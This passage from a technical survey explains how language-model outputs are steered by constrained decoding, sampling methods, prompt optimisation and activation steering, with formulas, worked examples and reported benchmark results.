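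Masking replaces V in the exact rule with 1 wherever V is positive, so it treats a token that almost always leads to a valid text the same as one that hardly ever does. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a starker example. A model writes five binary digits at random, and the grammar accepts 00000 and any string that starts with 1. That makes 17 valid strings, so each should have a probability of 1/17. Masking gives 00000 a probability of 1/2, because it is the only valid string that starts with 0.

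Masking does not fully guarantee valid output, because a decoder can keep opening brackets until it reaches its length limit. No single step is an error, since the brackets could still be closed later. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (Dang, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested this on function calls in JSON, a common data format, with a limit of 128 tokens. Only about 95% of the masked outputs were valid.

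Their remedy works for any constraint that can be checked by a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states that reads a text token by token and ends in an accepting state if the text is valid. The decoder works backwards from the last position to find which states can still reach an accepting state in the tokens that remain, and it masks any token that leads to a different state. All outputs were then valid, and generation took 1.10 times as long as without any constraint, compared with 1.08 times for ordinary masking. The distortion remains, because the mask still doesn't depend on how likely a valid ending is.

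### Estimating the value function

Nobody can compute V exactly for a large model, because it averages over every possible continuation. But estimating V is an ordinary prediction problem, and the base model can generate the training data. In *Controllable Text Generation with Neurally-Decomposed Oracle*, Meng, Lu and colleagues (2022) sample texts from the base model, check whether each finished text meets the constraint, and use the result to label every partial text that led to it. A smaller network, NADO, learns to predict the label from the partial text. The best possible prediction is the share of continuations that meet the constraint, which is V.

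Small errors in V can add up over a long text. If every estimate is within a factor δ of the truth, Meng and colleagues prove that the resulting distribution diverges from the target by less than (2L + 2) ln δ nats for a text of L tokens. With estimates within 10% and a text of 100 tokens, the bound is about 19 nats, which guarantees almost nothing. But if the estimates are also consistent, meaning that each equals the average of the estimates one token later, the bound falls to 2 ln δ, or 0.19 nats, whatever the length. The training loss therefore penalises inconsistency as well as wrong predictions.

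In a test on translation with a required level of formality, NADO scored 3 points higher than an earlier method, FUDGE, on BLEU, which measures overlap with reference translations. NADO also met the formality requirement more often. FUDGE uses the same rule but trains its predictor on outside data. Meng and colleagues attribute its lower quality to the mismatch between that data and the base model, since V depends on how this particular model would continue the text.

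The same predictor can work for a distributional constraint. If R is the predicted chance that a review will name the waiter, the value function for a multiplier λ is 1 + (exp(λ) − 1)R. For half of the reviews to name the waiter, exp(λ) was 4, so the value is 1 + 3R. A different required share changes only the number in front of R, so the network needs no retraining. Meng and colleagues derive an equivalent formula but test only hard constraints.

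When the constraint is a grammar, the masking software already tracks where the text stands in it, and Özgü and colleagues predict V from that state and the candidate token. They draw 1,000 unconstrained texts for each grammar, label them valid or invalid, and fit a logistic regression, which takes at most five minutes. During generation, the decoder adds the logarithm of each permitted token's predicted V to that token's logit.

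This reduced the average divergence from the target from 0.16 with masking to 0.04 on 14 grammars for bit-vector expressions, which are formulas that describe operations on binary numbers. It also took less time per text (2.5 seconds against 3.0), probably because the decoder got into fewer situations that force a long ending. The results on database queries were less clear, since masking remained the closest to the target on one of the four grammars, the only one that joins tables. A parser's state also can't show when the base model gives a low probability to what the grammar allows. If two partial texts leave the parser in the same state, the prediction is the same for both, even if the base model would finish them very differently.

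Ctrl-G, a method from 2024, replaces the language model with a companion model simple enough for an exact sum over all continuations. The companion is a hidden Markov model, which moves among a fixed set of hidden states and emits a token from each one. The next state depends only on the current one, so the model generates poor text, but the probabilities of its continuations are easy to compute. Ctrl-G pairs each hidden state with each state of the automaton that checks the constraint, then computes the chance of a valid text from each pair at each position. At the last position, this chance is 1 if the automaton accepts and 0 otherwise. At every earlier position, it is the average over the possible next pairs, so a single backward pass computes all the values.

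Dang and colleagues extend this to more compact automata. For their grammar of SQL, the usual language for database queries, the compact automaton had about 32,000 states, while the kind Ctrl-G requires didn't fit in memory. Sampling two million texts to fit the companion took about two hours of GPU time, and training it took up to three more. Generation then took 3 to 10 times as long as without the companion, depending on its size.

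### Rejection sampling and best-of-n

The simplest way to avoid the value function is rejection sampling, in which the model generates whole texts and the decoder discards those that break the constraint. The remaining texts are exact samples from the target. If a share Z of the base model's texts pass, each valid text takes 1/Z attempts on average. This number is the exponential of the target's divergence from the base model, so a divergence of 1 nat requires about 3 attempts per text and 10 nats requires about 22,000.

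Language models can fail to follow a strict format almost every time. Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*, asked an 8-billion-parameter Llama model for test files for a database engine. Only 2 of its 500 files followed the required grammar.

Rejection wastes less if the decoder records its failures. *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (Parys, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) stores every invalid beginning in a tree and subtracts its probability from later draws. In effect, V starts at 1 everywhere and falls as the decoder finds invalid beginnings. The method also stores every token that the grammar would have forbidden along the way, including those the model didn't choose. In a small example with sums such as 1+0+1, one failed attempt rules out more than 60% of the base model's probability, compared with 9% if the decoder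 stores only the failure. The samples remain exact because the decoder still discards any invalid text, and only texts that are certain to fail lose probability.

This method needed 183 attempts on average to produce 100 valid molecules, compared with 793 for plain rejection. On Spider, a benchmark of questions to translate into SQL, it averaged 1.11 attempts per query and produced correct queries 57.8% of the time, compared with 52.5% for masking. Plain rejection did almost as well (57.6%) with about two attempts. There is little room to improve on rejection when a model already gets the format right half the time. The method works poorly when invalid texts have little in common, for example if the constraint requires a particular word at position 20, because each failure then rules out only one of a huge number of possible beginnings.

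A reward with no pass mark calls for best-of-n sampling, in which the model generates n texts and the decoder keeps the one with the highest reward. This needs neither β nor a value function, and the distance it can move from the base model has a limit:

KL( best-of-n ‖ p0 ) ≤ ln n − (n − 1)/n

To see why, let u be the share of the base model's texts that score below a given text. For a single draw, u is uniform between 0 and 1. The winner has a given u if one of the n draws has that value and the other n − 1 score lower, so the density of the winner's u is n u^(n−1). The divergence is the average of ln(n u^(n−1)) over winners. Since ln u averages −1/n for the winner, the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. This formula is exact if no two texts tie and no single text has a noticeable share of the probability. Otherwise the divergence is smaller.

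Best-of-4 gives the four reviews an average reward of 1.12 and a divergence of 0.50 nats, below the limit of 0.64. The target distribution with the same divergence (at β ≈ 0.64) has an average reward of 1.17, so best-of-4 comes close to the highest reward possible at that divergence. The limit grows slowly with n, to 1.8 nats for n = 16, 3.6 for n = 100 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. This protects the base model's fluency, but it also means that rare properties need many samples. If the reward is faulty, a larger n also raises the chance of selecting a text whose reward is too high.

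### Sequential Monte Carlo

Waiting until the end wastes effort on texts that went wrong early. Sequential Monte Carlo runs several partial texts, called particles, side by side and moves effort from bad ones to good ones as it goes. Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, repeat three steps:

1. Extend each particle by one token, drawn from the masked distribution.
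2. Multiply its weight by the total probability that the base model gave to the permitted tokens. If a slower check is available, such as running the code so far, multiply by the change in its score too.
3. If a few particles hold most of the weight, draw a new set from the old one in proportion to the weights. Good particles get copied and bad ones disappear.

In the example with a and b, roughly five of the ten particles start with a and the rest with b. Masking then forces x as the second token in all of them. Because x had a probability of 0.9 after a and 0.1 after b, each particle is given the corresponding probability as its new weight. This corrects the same error from masking as before, since the particles that start with a now have 90% of the total weight, as the target requires.

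Weighting corrects mistakes only after they have been sampled, so the number of particles matters. With two particles, there is a 25% chance that both begin with b, and weighting cannot then recover a. In general, the number of particles needed grows exponentially with the target's divergence from the distribution that proposes the tokens. *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) notes that importance sampling, the weighting method used here, gives an unbiased estimate of Z but a biased approximation of the distribution for any finite number of particles.

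Loula and colleagues added the parts of their method one by one. With ten particles and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the accuracy on Spider was:

| Method | Correct queries |
|---|---|
| Base model | 53.1% |
| Masking | 55.9% |
| Masking, then a check of column names in each finished query | 58.1% |
| Masking with corrected weights | 59.7% |
| Corrected weights and the check | 61.8% |
| The same with copying of good particles (full method) | 62.0% |

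Correcting the distribution added about 4 points here, close to the 5 points that separate exact sampling from masking in Parys and colleagues' test. In another task, where the model must state a robot's goal in a planning language, the correction barely changed the score (8.6% with masking and 8.3% with corrected weights), but the full method reached 41.9%. Most of that gain comes from its extra check, which simulates a correct plan and tests whether the result fits the stated goal. The model has no such simulator, so the 41.9% shows how well the method can use outside information but is weak evidence about masking.

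A better proposal should reduce the number of particles needed, and Dang and colleagues tested this with their companion model. On 500 Spider questions with eight particles, ordinary masking got 67.2% right, masking with the length limit 69.0% and the companion model 69.1%. With one particle, the companion model did worst (56.2% against 59.8% for masking) because a single particle gets no correction. On this task, knowing which endings fit within the limit gave nearly all the benefit with a small fraction of the companion model's computation. On JSON function calls, adding particles improved accuracy faster with the companion model than with the length limit alone.

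Markov chain Monte Carlo revises one complete text instead. Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues start from a masked sample, cut it at a random point and regenerate the rest with masking. They accept or reject the new version according to its probability under the base model and how easily masking produces it. In the example, the chain always accepts a move from bx to ax and accepts the reverse move one time in nine, so in the long run it spends 90% of its time on ax. After ten revisions, the divergence from the target was between 2.1 and 5.1 times lower than with masking alone, depending on where they cut. Regenerating the whole text each time gave the lowest divergence.

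Their test files for the database engine also exercised more of its code. An automatic bug-finding program reached 28.3% of the engine's branches with the masked files and 33.7% with the revised ones. But the version that reached the most branches was the furthest of the three from the target. The differences between the three were small, but a user who wants varied tests may not want ones that match p* exactly.

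### Searching with gradients

Gradient methods always work on a complete draft, so they have no unfinished text to evaluate. They combine the base model and the reward into an energy,

E(y) = −ln p0(y) − r(y)/β

which is low for texts that are probable under the target. Since there is no such thing as a small step from one word to another, they replace the text with continuous numbers. MuCoCO, the 2021 method by Kumar and colleagues, uses a blend of tokens at each position. COLD, which Qin and colleagues introduced in 2022, uses logits, and MuCoLa, Kumar and colleagues' method from the same year, uses the vectors with which the model represents tokens.

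To get varied texts, COLD and MuCoLa add noise to every step of size η, a technique called Langevin dynamics:

draft ← draft − η ∇E(draft) + √(2η) · noise

With small steps and enough time, the drafts occur in proportion to exp(−E). This would be the target distribution if texts were continuous, but each draft must be turned back into words at the end. Suppose the constraint requires a positivity of 0.6, "decent" scores 0.5 and "superb" scores 1, and the base model gives "decent" a much higher probability. A blend of 80% "decent" and 20% "superb" scores 0.6 and stays close to the more probable word. Rounding it to the nearest word gives "decent", which fails the constraint.

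Gradient-based methods suit requirements that only a classifier can judge, such as tone. They have become less favoured for strict formats. Parys and colleagues describe them as computationally demanding and unable to guarantee validity, and none of the seven methods in their comparison uses gradients.

### Decoding as optimisation over next-token distributions

Users adjust everyday decoding settings such as temperature by trial and error, but these settings also solve an optimisation problem. It is the one that Ji and colleagues pose for a single token, and they call it the master problem: choose the q that maximises

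Σ q(v) s(v) − κ Ω(q), with q restricted to a permitted set

where s(v) is the model's score for token v, Ω is a penalty on the shape of q, and κ is the strength of that penalty.

At the optimum, moving a little probability from one token to another can't improve the total. So every token with positive probability must have the same adjusted score, s(v) − κ ∂Ω/∂q(v), and no token with zero probability can have a higher one. The familiar decoding rules follow from this condition:

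- With κ = 0, only the top token can have positive probability (greedy decoding).
- With Ω = Σ q ln q, the condition gives q(v) proportional to exp(s(v)/κ). This is softmax with κ as the temperature.
- Top-k sampling has the same penalty but permits only the k highest-scoring tokens. Top-p sampling permits the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p.
- With Ω = ½ Σ q², the condition gives q(v) = (s(v) − η)/κ for tokens that score above a threshold η and zero for the others. This is sparse decoding, and η follows from the requirement that the probabilities sum to 1.

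For the three tokens with scores of 3, 2 and 0, the rules give:

| Rule | Score 3 | Score 2 | Score 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Softmax, temperature 1 | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| Softmax, temperature 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.002 |
| Top-k with k = 2, temperature 1 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0 |
| Sparse, κ = 2 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 |

Softmax never gives a token exactly zero probability, because q ln q becomes infinitely steep as q approaches zero. Sparse decoding uses q², whose slope stays finite, so it can drop unlikely tokens without a separate cut-off.

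Ji and colleagues also use the master problem to design Best-of-K, a rule for users who draw several samples and want good alternatives among them. A token with probability q appears at least once in K draws with probability 1 − (1 − q)^K. For K = 5, raising q from 10% to 20% lifts that chance from 41% to 67%, but raising it from 50% to 60% adds only 2 points. Best-of-K rewards this coverage and adds a KL penalty for moving away from the model's distribution. No formula gives the solution, so the decoder approximates it with five small updates per token, which add about one second to a 16-second run.

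They tested Best-of-K with Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. At a temperature of 0.9, ordinary sampling solved 53.0% and Best-of-K 71.6%. But ordinary sampling solved 72.6% at a temperature of 0.25, so Best-of-K mostly recovers the accuracy lost by sampling at a high temperature. The objective suggests why. Without the coverage term, its solution is q(v) proportional to p(v) exp(s(v)/κ), where p is the model's distribution at the chosen temperature. With κ = 0.2, the setting that gave 71.6%, and a nominal temperature of 0.9, this amounts to sampling at a temperature of about 0.16. A fairer test would compare the variety of Best-of-K and ordinary sampling at the same accuracy. *Composable Decoding on the Probability Simplex* comes closer to this by measuring accuracy, success over several samples and diversity together. It reports that combined penalties reach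 trade-offs that no single penalty does.

The master problem can also express the exact rule for the next token. If the score is ln V and the penalty is KL divergence from the base model, with κ = 1, the solution is the base probability times V. But this still requires knowing V. A model's logits show how likely a token is now, and the objective for one step can't make up for missing information about the rest of the text.

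Best-of-K is limited because it counts the tokens that K draws would cover after the same beginning. Once the K texts differ, they no longer share a beginning, and covering many tokens at each step doesn't guarantee that any finished solution is correct.

Temperature has the same problem when it is applied to each token rather than to whole texts. In the earlier case, token A has a probability of 0.6 and ten equally likely continuations, while token B has a probability of 0.4 and two continuations, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. A temperature of 0.5 squares each token's probability and rescales, so the decoder picks A 69% of the time. Squaring and rescaling the probabilities of whole texts instead gives the ten texts that begin with A a combined share of only 22%, because each of them is improbable on its own.

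*When are likely answers right?* (2026) examines this sharpening of whole texts, known as power sampling, and shows that it too needs a term that accounts for how the text might continue. One recent method estimates this term by sampling continuations of the most likely next tokens. It introduces errors because it samples a limited number of continuations, ignores less likely tokens and works through the text in blocks.

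## How is choosing a prompt an optimisation problem?

Changing the weights or the decoder requires access that many users don't have, but anyone who can use a model can change its prompt. Adding "Write warmly" to every request for a restaurant review, for example, shifts the distribution of reviews. To find the instruction that works best, treat the instruction u as the control setting:

choose u to maximise R(u) = E[ r(x, y) ], with x drawn from the inputs and y from p0(y | u, x)

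The same instruction precedes every input, so R(u) averages over the inputs as well as over the model's responses. *p1* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this objective to find system prompts, the instructions that a developer places before each user's message. Unlike J, R(u) has no KL penalty, and most prompt searches don't add one.

A prompt can affect a response much as a small change to the weights would, but the weights stay fixed. The model must therefore already be able to do most of what the prompt asks. *Skill Neologisms* (2026) states this informally by requiring that the task not be too different from those in pretraining.

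### Why the search is hard

A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10^23 five-token prompts. Deng, Wang and colleagues explain in *RLPrompt* (2022) that gradient descent can't search these prompts directly because tokens are discrete, with no small steps between them.

The reward is also noisy. Suppose one instruction leads to a correct answer 50% of the time and another 55%. With 100 answers for each, the measured difference has a standard error of 7 points, which is more than the true difference. Reducing the standard error to 2.5 points takes about 800 answers per instruction.

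Gao and colleagues separate the noise from the real differences. If they try N prompts M times each on one question, the expected variance of the measured scores is

(N − 1)/N² · Σ p_n(1 − p_n)/M + (1/N) Σ (p_n − p̄)²

where p_n is the true success rate with prompt n and p̄ is the average of these rates. The first term is sampling noise, which shrinks as M grows. The second is the variance among the prompts, which is what a search needs to detect. For the two instructions above, with 100 answers each, the noise is 0.0012 and the real variance is 0.0006.

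Adding training questions can make the search for a good prompt harder. Suppose prompt A succeeds on 80% of geometry problems and 20% of algebra problems, and prompt B does the reverse. They differ by 60 points on either subject alone, but both score 50% on an equal mix. Gao and colleagues found this cancellation on AIME, a mathematics competition. It was much weaker on IFBench, a test of following exact output requirements, where a prompt that helps with one request tends to help with the others.

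### Reinforcement learning over prompts

One search method trains a second model to write the prompts. In Deng and colleagues' system, a small trainable layer inside a frozen version of GPT-2 picks a prompt token by token. The reward depends on what the task model produces with the finished prompt. Some inputs earn high rewards with almost any prompt, so the system compares each prompt's reward only with the rewards of other prompts for the same input. In a test where GPT-2 rewrote negative reviews as positive ones, the learned five-token prompts scored 61.4 on a combined measure of content, tone and fluency, compared with 53.4 for hand-written prompts.

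Gao and colleagues use a whole language model with 4 billion parameters as the prompt writer. Each round of training has four steps:

1. The writer produces 16 system prompts.
2. A frozen model answers the training questions under each prompt.
3. Each prompt's reward is its share of correct answers.
4. GRPO changes the writer's weights so that prompts with above-average rewards become more likely.

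To strengthen the signal, they also tried training on only the few questions for which the choice of prompt matters most. The table shows the results when the frozen model was the same size as the writer:

| Test | Training questions | Gain in training reward | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | None | | 47.0% |
| AIME 2025 | All 30 from AIME 2024 | 0 | 47.2% |
| AIME 2025 | A chosen pair | 0.21 | 54.0% |
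| AIME 2025 | Another chosen pair | 0.09 | 50.1% |
| AIME 2025 | One chosen question | 0.07 | 47.8% |
| IFBench | None | | 35.0% |
| IFBench | All 64 | 0.15 | 39.5% |
| IFBench | 16 chosen questions | 0.18 | 37.4% |
| IFBench | One chosen question | 0.38 | 35.4% |

Surprisingly, two questions can be enough to improve a model's mathematics score by 7 points. The winning prompt calls for an unedited stream of thought with dead ends, doubts and backtracking, so it probably works by getting the model to reason at greater length. The result is somewhat fragile, since the other chosen pair of questions gave less than half the gain, and the best pair added only 1.4 points for a model with 1.7 billion parameters.

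### Language models that revise prompts

Reinforcement learning reduces each response to a number, but a failed answer or a compiler's error message often shows what went wrong. A language model can use this information to suggest a better prompt.

*What Should the Reflector See?* (2026) traces how these searches developed. An early method, APE, has a language model infer instructions from examples and keeps the instructions that score highest. OPRO gives the model earlier prompts with their scores and asks for a better one. ProTeGi and TextGrad add written criticism, which they call a textual gradient, of the current prompt's failures.

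The name "textual gradient" is misleading, as the title of *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (2025) suggests. The process asks a language model to comment on each output, then to turn the comments into advice about the prompt, and then to rewrite the prompt accordingly. None of these steps computes a derivative. A small enough step along a true gradient improves the score, but a rewritten prompt may be worse, so the search has to test it.

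Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, build this testing into an evolutionary search. They set aside some of the training examples for validation and repeat these steps until they have used up a fixed number of trial runs:

1. Choose a prompt from the pool, favouring those with the best score on many individual validation examples.
2. Run it on a few other training examples and collect the responses, scores and any written feedback.
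3. Give all this to a language model and ask for a revised prompt.
4. Run the revision on the same examples. If it scores higher, add it to the pool and score it on the validation examples.

At the end, the search returns the prompt with the highest average validation score. Step 1 matters because a prompt with a mediocre average may be the only one that solves a certain kind of problem. Over four tasks, the rule in Step 1 raised the average score by 12.4 points, while always revising the best prompt so far raised it by 6.1.

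With Qwen3-8B, optimising the prompt with GEPA raised the average score over six tasks from 45.2 to 54.9, while training the weights with GRPO raised it to 48.9. GEPA used about 3,900 trial runs per task, compared with 24,000 for GRPO. But GRPO did better on AIME 2025, scoring 38.0% to GEPA's 32.0%.

GEPA's largest gain, from 42.3% to 62.3%, was on questions that require information from several documents. The original prompt for writing the second search query was a single line naming the input and output fields. GEPA's final version explained that the query should find documents the first search had missed. A careful person would have explained this from the start, so part of the gain comes from the poor original prompt. Comparing GEPA with a good hand-written prompt would show how large that part is.

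In Gao and colleagues' tests, GEPA and reinforcement learning on all the training questions both reached about 39% on IFBench, and neither noticeably improved AIME scores. Written feedback apparently doesn't solve the problem of noise hiding the differences between prompts.

### Continuous prompts

A model turns each token of the prompt into a vector, called an embedding, before the first layer. A soft prompt replaces some of these embeddings with vectors that needn't correspond to any word. Because these vectors can be changed in small steps, gradient descent can train them while the model's weights stay frozen.

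Li and Liang (2021), in *Prefix-Tuning*, go further and train the activations of a few imaginary tokens at every layer. The prefix P maximises the probability of example outputs:

choose P to maximise the average of ln p0(y | P, x) over example pairs (x, y)

This is ordinary supervised training with a different set of adjustable numbers. Updating the prefix directly was unstable, so an auxiliary network generated it from a smaller matrix during training and was then discarded. With 0.1% as many trainable numbers as the full model, the prefix roughly matched full retraining at describing tables in words but did worse at summarising news (35.1 against 37.3 on ROUGE-L, a measure of overlap with reference summaries). *How You Begin is How You Reason* (2026) instead trains soft prompts on rewards, starting from the embeddings of a written prompt.

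Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, show why free vectors can do better than words. They trained small networks to predict flips of coins with random biases, then looked for a six-token prefix that would prepare a network for a coin that lands heads 20% of the time. After k heads in six flips, an ideal predictor gives the next flip a (k + 1)/8 chance of heads. The closest this can get to 20% is 25%, so even the best of the 64 real sequences fell short. Six trained vectors made the predictions optimal by putting the network into a state that no sequence of six flips produces. However, trained vectors couldn't prepare the network optimally for an equal mixture of two coins.

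A recent use of trained prefixes is to replace long documents. A model normally stores two vectors, a key and a value, for every earlier token at every layer, and attention uses them to retrieve information. *Cartridges* (2025) trains a much shorter set of keys and values to stand in for the document's own. *Cartridges at Scale* (2026) gives the compression as 10 to 100 times. The training minimises

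KL( p0(· | document, s) ‖ p0(· | prefix, s) )

for each next token, where s is a partial conversation about the document. *Cartridges* also tested low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small addition to the weight matrices, for the same purpose. The trained prefix did better both on the document's subject and outside it.

The drawback of soft prompts is that people can't read them. *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts* (Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill, 2026) trained a model to describe them in words. When used as prompts, the descriptions kept an average of 32% of the soft prompts' performance.

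### What keeps the output fluent?

Deng and colleagues rewarded prompts for the content and tone of the rewritten reviews, but not for their fluency. The reviews still scored 89.5 for fluency, compared with 75.6 for a method that retrained GPT-2 by reinforcement learning. The prompts were often gibberish, such as "Parameters Comparison )=( Compare either".

Deng and colleagues suggest that freezing the weights preserved the model's fluency. This makes sense, because p0(y | u, x) is just the base model's distribution over text that follows u and x. Pretraining has taught the model to continue most contexts with reasonable text, and a prompt search can't undo that. However, the prompts still lowered fluency, which was 97.6 without them.

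Frozen weights also don't usefully limit KL( p0(y | u, x) ‖ p0(y | x) ), the distance between the model's outputs with and without the instruction. A capable model will print "wonderful" forty times, or repeat the same review every time, if prompted to. Either prompt could score best under a reward that only measures praise, so a prompt search can collapse just as training can.

Even an innocent-looking prompt can change a model's outputs greatly. Agrawal and colleagues reversed the reward in the prompt optimiser GEPA to find instructions that lower accuracy without changing the task. One of these instructions added facts about honey, the Nile and dolphins to a mathematics prompt. GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 76% to 10%, mainly because most responses ended with the answer placeholder instead of the answer.

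Anyone with access to the model's probabilities can restore the penalty by estimating this divergence from sampled responses, as in training, and subtracting β times the estimate from the reward.

Trivedi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Align-Pro*, penalise the prompt writer instead. Let ρ0(u | x) be the original writer's distribution over prompts and R(x, u) the expected reward with prompt u. If β is now the price of each nat by which the writer departs from ρ0, the best distribution over prompts is

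ρ*(u | x) = ρ0(u | x) exp( R(x, u)/β ) / Z

This is the formula for p* with prompts in place of output texts. The penalty also indirectly limits how much the outputs can change, since passing two distributions through the same frozen model can't increase their divergence. If the writer's distribution over prompts diverges from the original writer's by 2 nats, the resulting output distribution diverges by at most 2 nats from the one the original writer's prompts would have produced. But that distribution may be far from the model's output distribution without a rewritten prompt.

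Without a penalty for departing from the base model, a trained prefix can disturb answers it was not meant to affect. The KL divergence in the *Cartridges* objective only covers conversations about the document. In *Cartridges++*, Laguna, Monteiro and colleagues (2026) found that the prefixes disturbed answers to unrelated questions more than the full document did. Some answers attributed invented quotations to the document. One remedy was to mix general questions into the training and make the model with the prefix match the base model on them, which amounts to a KL penalty for those questions. The other was to remove the prefix whenever a classifier judged a question to be unrelated.

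### Overfitting to the scoring examples

A search that tries many prompts tends to pick one whose score was partly luck. Suppose 20 prompts all have a true accuracy of 50%, and each gets an independent score based on 100 answers. The highest score will average about 59%. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) notes that overfitting is particularly common with few examples. Across five benchmarks, Mitra and Mahmud's *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026) found an average gain of 7.9 points on the validation examples and 5.2 on new ones.

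A prompt can also improve the training score for reasons that don't apply to new problems. In Gao and colleagues' IFBench results, training on one question gave the largest gain in training reward but almost no gain on the test. GEPA's prompt for AIME included detailed advice about line segments of fixed length between the two axes, which is useful for very few problems.

Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *TextReg*, try to prevent this by penalising prompts that are both long and narrow:

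minimise training loss + λ × (length in tokens) × (1 − average scope of the rules)

A rule's scope is how widely it applies across inputs. In a prompt for counting objects, "list each item before counting" applies to many inputs, while a rule about whether tomatoes are vegetables applies to few. Nobody can measure scope exactly, so a language model judges whether each revision has made the prompt narrower. If it has, the next revision is meant to widen it.

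TextGrad and TextReg optimised prompts on puzzles with three objects, and the prompts were then tested on puzzles with five or seven. For Phi-3.5-Mini on five-object logic puzzles, TextGrad's prompt scored 46.1% and TextReg's 57.9%, but a plain request to reason step by step scored 57.0%. Almost all of TextReg's lead over TextGrad was therefore due to TextGrad's prompt doing worse than the plain request. On seven-object tracking puzzles with Llama-3.1-8B, optimisation helped much more: the plain request scored 48.5%, TextGrad 66.7% and TextReg 76.6%. The prompts were optimised using a different model, Qwen2.5-7B, so the low scores may reflect poor transfer between models as well as overfitting to easy puzzles.

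### Transfer between models

Written prompts often work on models other than the one used in the search. Agrawal and colleagues optimised prompts for Qwen3-8B and used them unchanged on GPT-4.1 Mini, raising its average score by 9.0 points. Prompts optimised for GPT-4.1 Mini raised the score by 12.2 points. Gao and colleagues' best mathematics prompt also helped a 30-billion-parameter model from the same family as the one used in the search.

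Transfer doesn't seem to depend on the prompt making sense to people, since Deng and colleagues' gibberish prompts also worked on other models. Prompts found with small models did as well or better on larger ones, while prompts found with large models often did much worse on smaller ones. Researchers can therefore save compute by searching with a small model and using the resulting prompt on a larger one. Soft prompts are much harder to reuse because each model has its own embedding space.

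## How is changing activations an optimisation problem?

A trained prefix changes what a model computes by adding activations for tokens that aren't in the text. Activation steering changes the activations of the real tokens instead. At a chosen layer, it replaces the activation vector h with

h′ = h + αv

where v is the steering vector and α its strength. The weights stay fixed, though adding a constant vector has the same effect as temporarily changing the layer's bias. The control setting φ consists of α, v, the layer and the token positions that receive the addition. A model with 2 billion parameters has about 2,000 activations per token at each layer, so v is a list of about 2,000 numbers.

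### The difference of means

The simplest way to find v needs no training. A researcher runs the model on texts with and without the wanted property, records the activations at one layer, and subtracts one average from the other. Suppose the layer has only two activations and the researcher records three reviews of each kind:

| Reviews | Activations | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | (0, 3), (2, 1), (4, 2) | (2, 2) |
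| Positive | (5, 2), (6, 4), (7, 3) | (6, 3) |

The steering vector is v = (4, 1). With α = 1, it moves the average negative review onto the average positive one.

An early version used a single pair of contrasting prompts, and later versions average over many pairs. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) found that this method beat two more elaborate alternatives on most tasks. One takes the direction in which the activations vary most, which may have little to do with the property. The other uses the weights of a classifier trained to separate the two groups.

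### The smallest change that matches the averages

The recipe contains no objective, but Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Surgery*, found a problem that it solves. Let h be the activations of a negative text, μ₋ and μ₊ the two group means, and s(h) = Wh + b any affine function (a matrix multiplication plus a constant). The problem is

minimise E‖s(h) − h‖² subject to E[ s(h) ] = μ₊

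The solution leaves W as the identity matrix and sets b = μ₊ − μ₋, which is the difference of means.

This is because the moves s(h) − h must average μ₊ − μ₋. The average squared length of the moves is at least the squared length of their average, with equality only if all the moves are the same. In the example, the minimum average squared length is 4² + 1² = 17, and only adding (4, 1) to every negative activation achieves it.

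In *ODESTEER*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2026) give another justification. Suppose both groups follow Gaussian distributions in which every activation has variance 1 and no two are correlated, although real activations don't meet these conditions. The gradient of ln( p₊(h)/p₋(h) ) then equals μ₊ − μ₋, so v is the direction in which the odds that h came from a positive text rise fastest.

Matching the means says nothing about how the activations spread around them. Singh and colleagues therefore add a second constraint, that the covariances (the variances and correlations) must match too. With Σ₋ and Σ₊ as the covariance matrices of the two groups, the solution becomes

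W = Σ₋^(−1/2) ( Σ₋^(1/2) Σ₊ Σ₋^(1/2) )^(1/2) Σ₋^(−1/2), b = μ₊ − Wμ₋

For a single activation, W is just the ratio of the two standard deviations.

They tested both solutions on the large version of GPT-2, changing the last layer's activations whenever these were closer to the toxic mean than to the non-toxic one. Matching the means reduced the share of toxic completions from 25% to 16%, and matching the covariances as well reduced it to 9%. The text also became less natural. Its perplexity, which measures how improbable the text is under another model, rose from 24.7 to 28.0 with the means matched and to 30.7 with both matched.

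### Moving one distribution onto another

A stricter requirement is that the steered activations have the same distribution as the positive ones, not just the same mean and covariance. Finding the cheapest way to achieve this is an optimal transport problem:

minimise E‖T(h) − h‖² subject to T(h) having the distribution of the positive activations

If both groups are Gaussian, the covariance-matching formula above is the solution. For a single activation with any distribution, the solution matches values by rank, with the lowest value in the negative group mapped to the lowest value in the positive group, and so on.

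Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues (2024), in *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations*, do this separately for each activation. They sort the recorded values a_i and b_i of the two groups and fit a straight line T(a) = ωa + c to the matched pairs by least squares:

ω = Σ (a_i − ā)(b_i − b̄) / Σ (a_i − ā)², c = b̄ − ωā

(The printed version of the formula has the b values in the denominator, which doesn't solve the stated problem.) For the first activation in the example, the line is T(a) = 0.5a + 5:

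| Negative value | 0 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After adding the difference of means | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| After transport | 5 | 6 | 7 |

The positive values range from 5 to 7, so the constant shift undershoots at one end and overshoots at the other. Rodríguez and colleagues argue that such shifts can push activations outside their usual range. They found that the spreads do differ between toxic and non-toxic sentences in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google.

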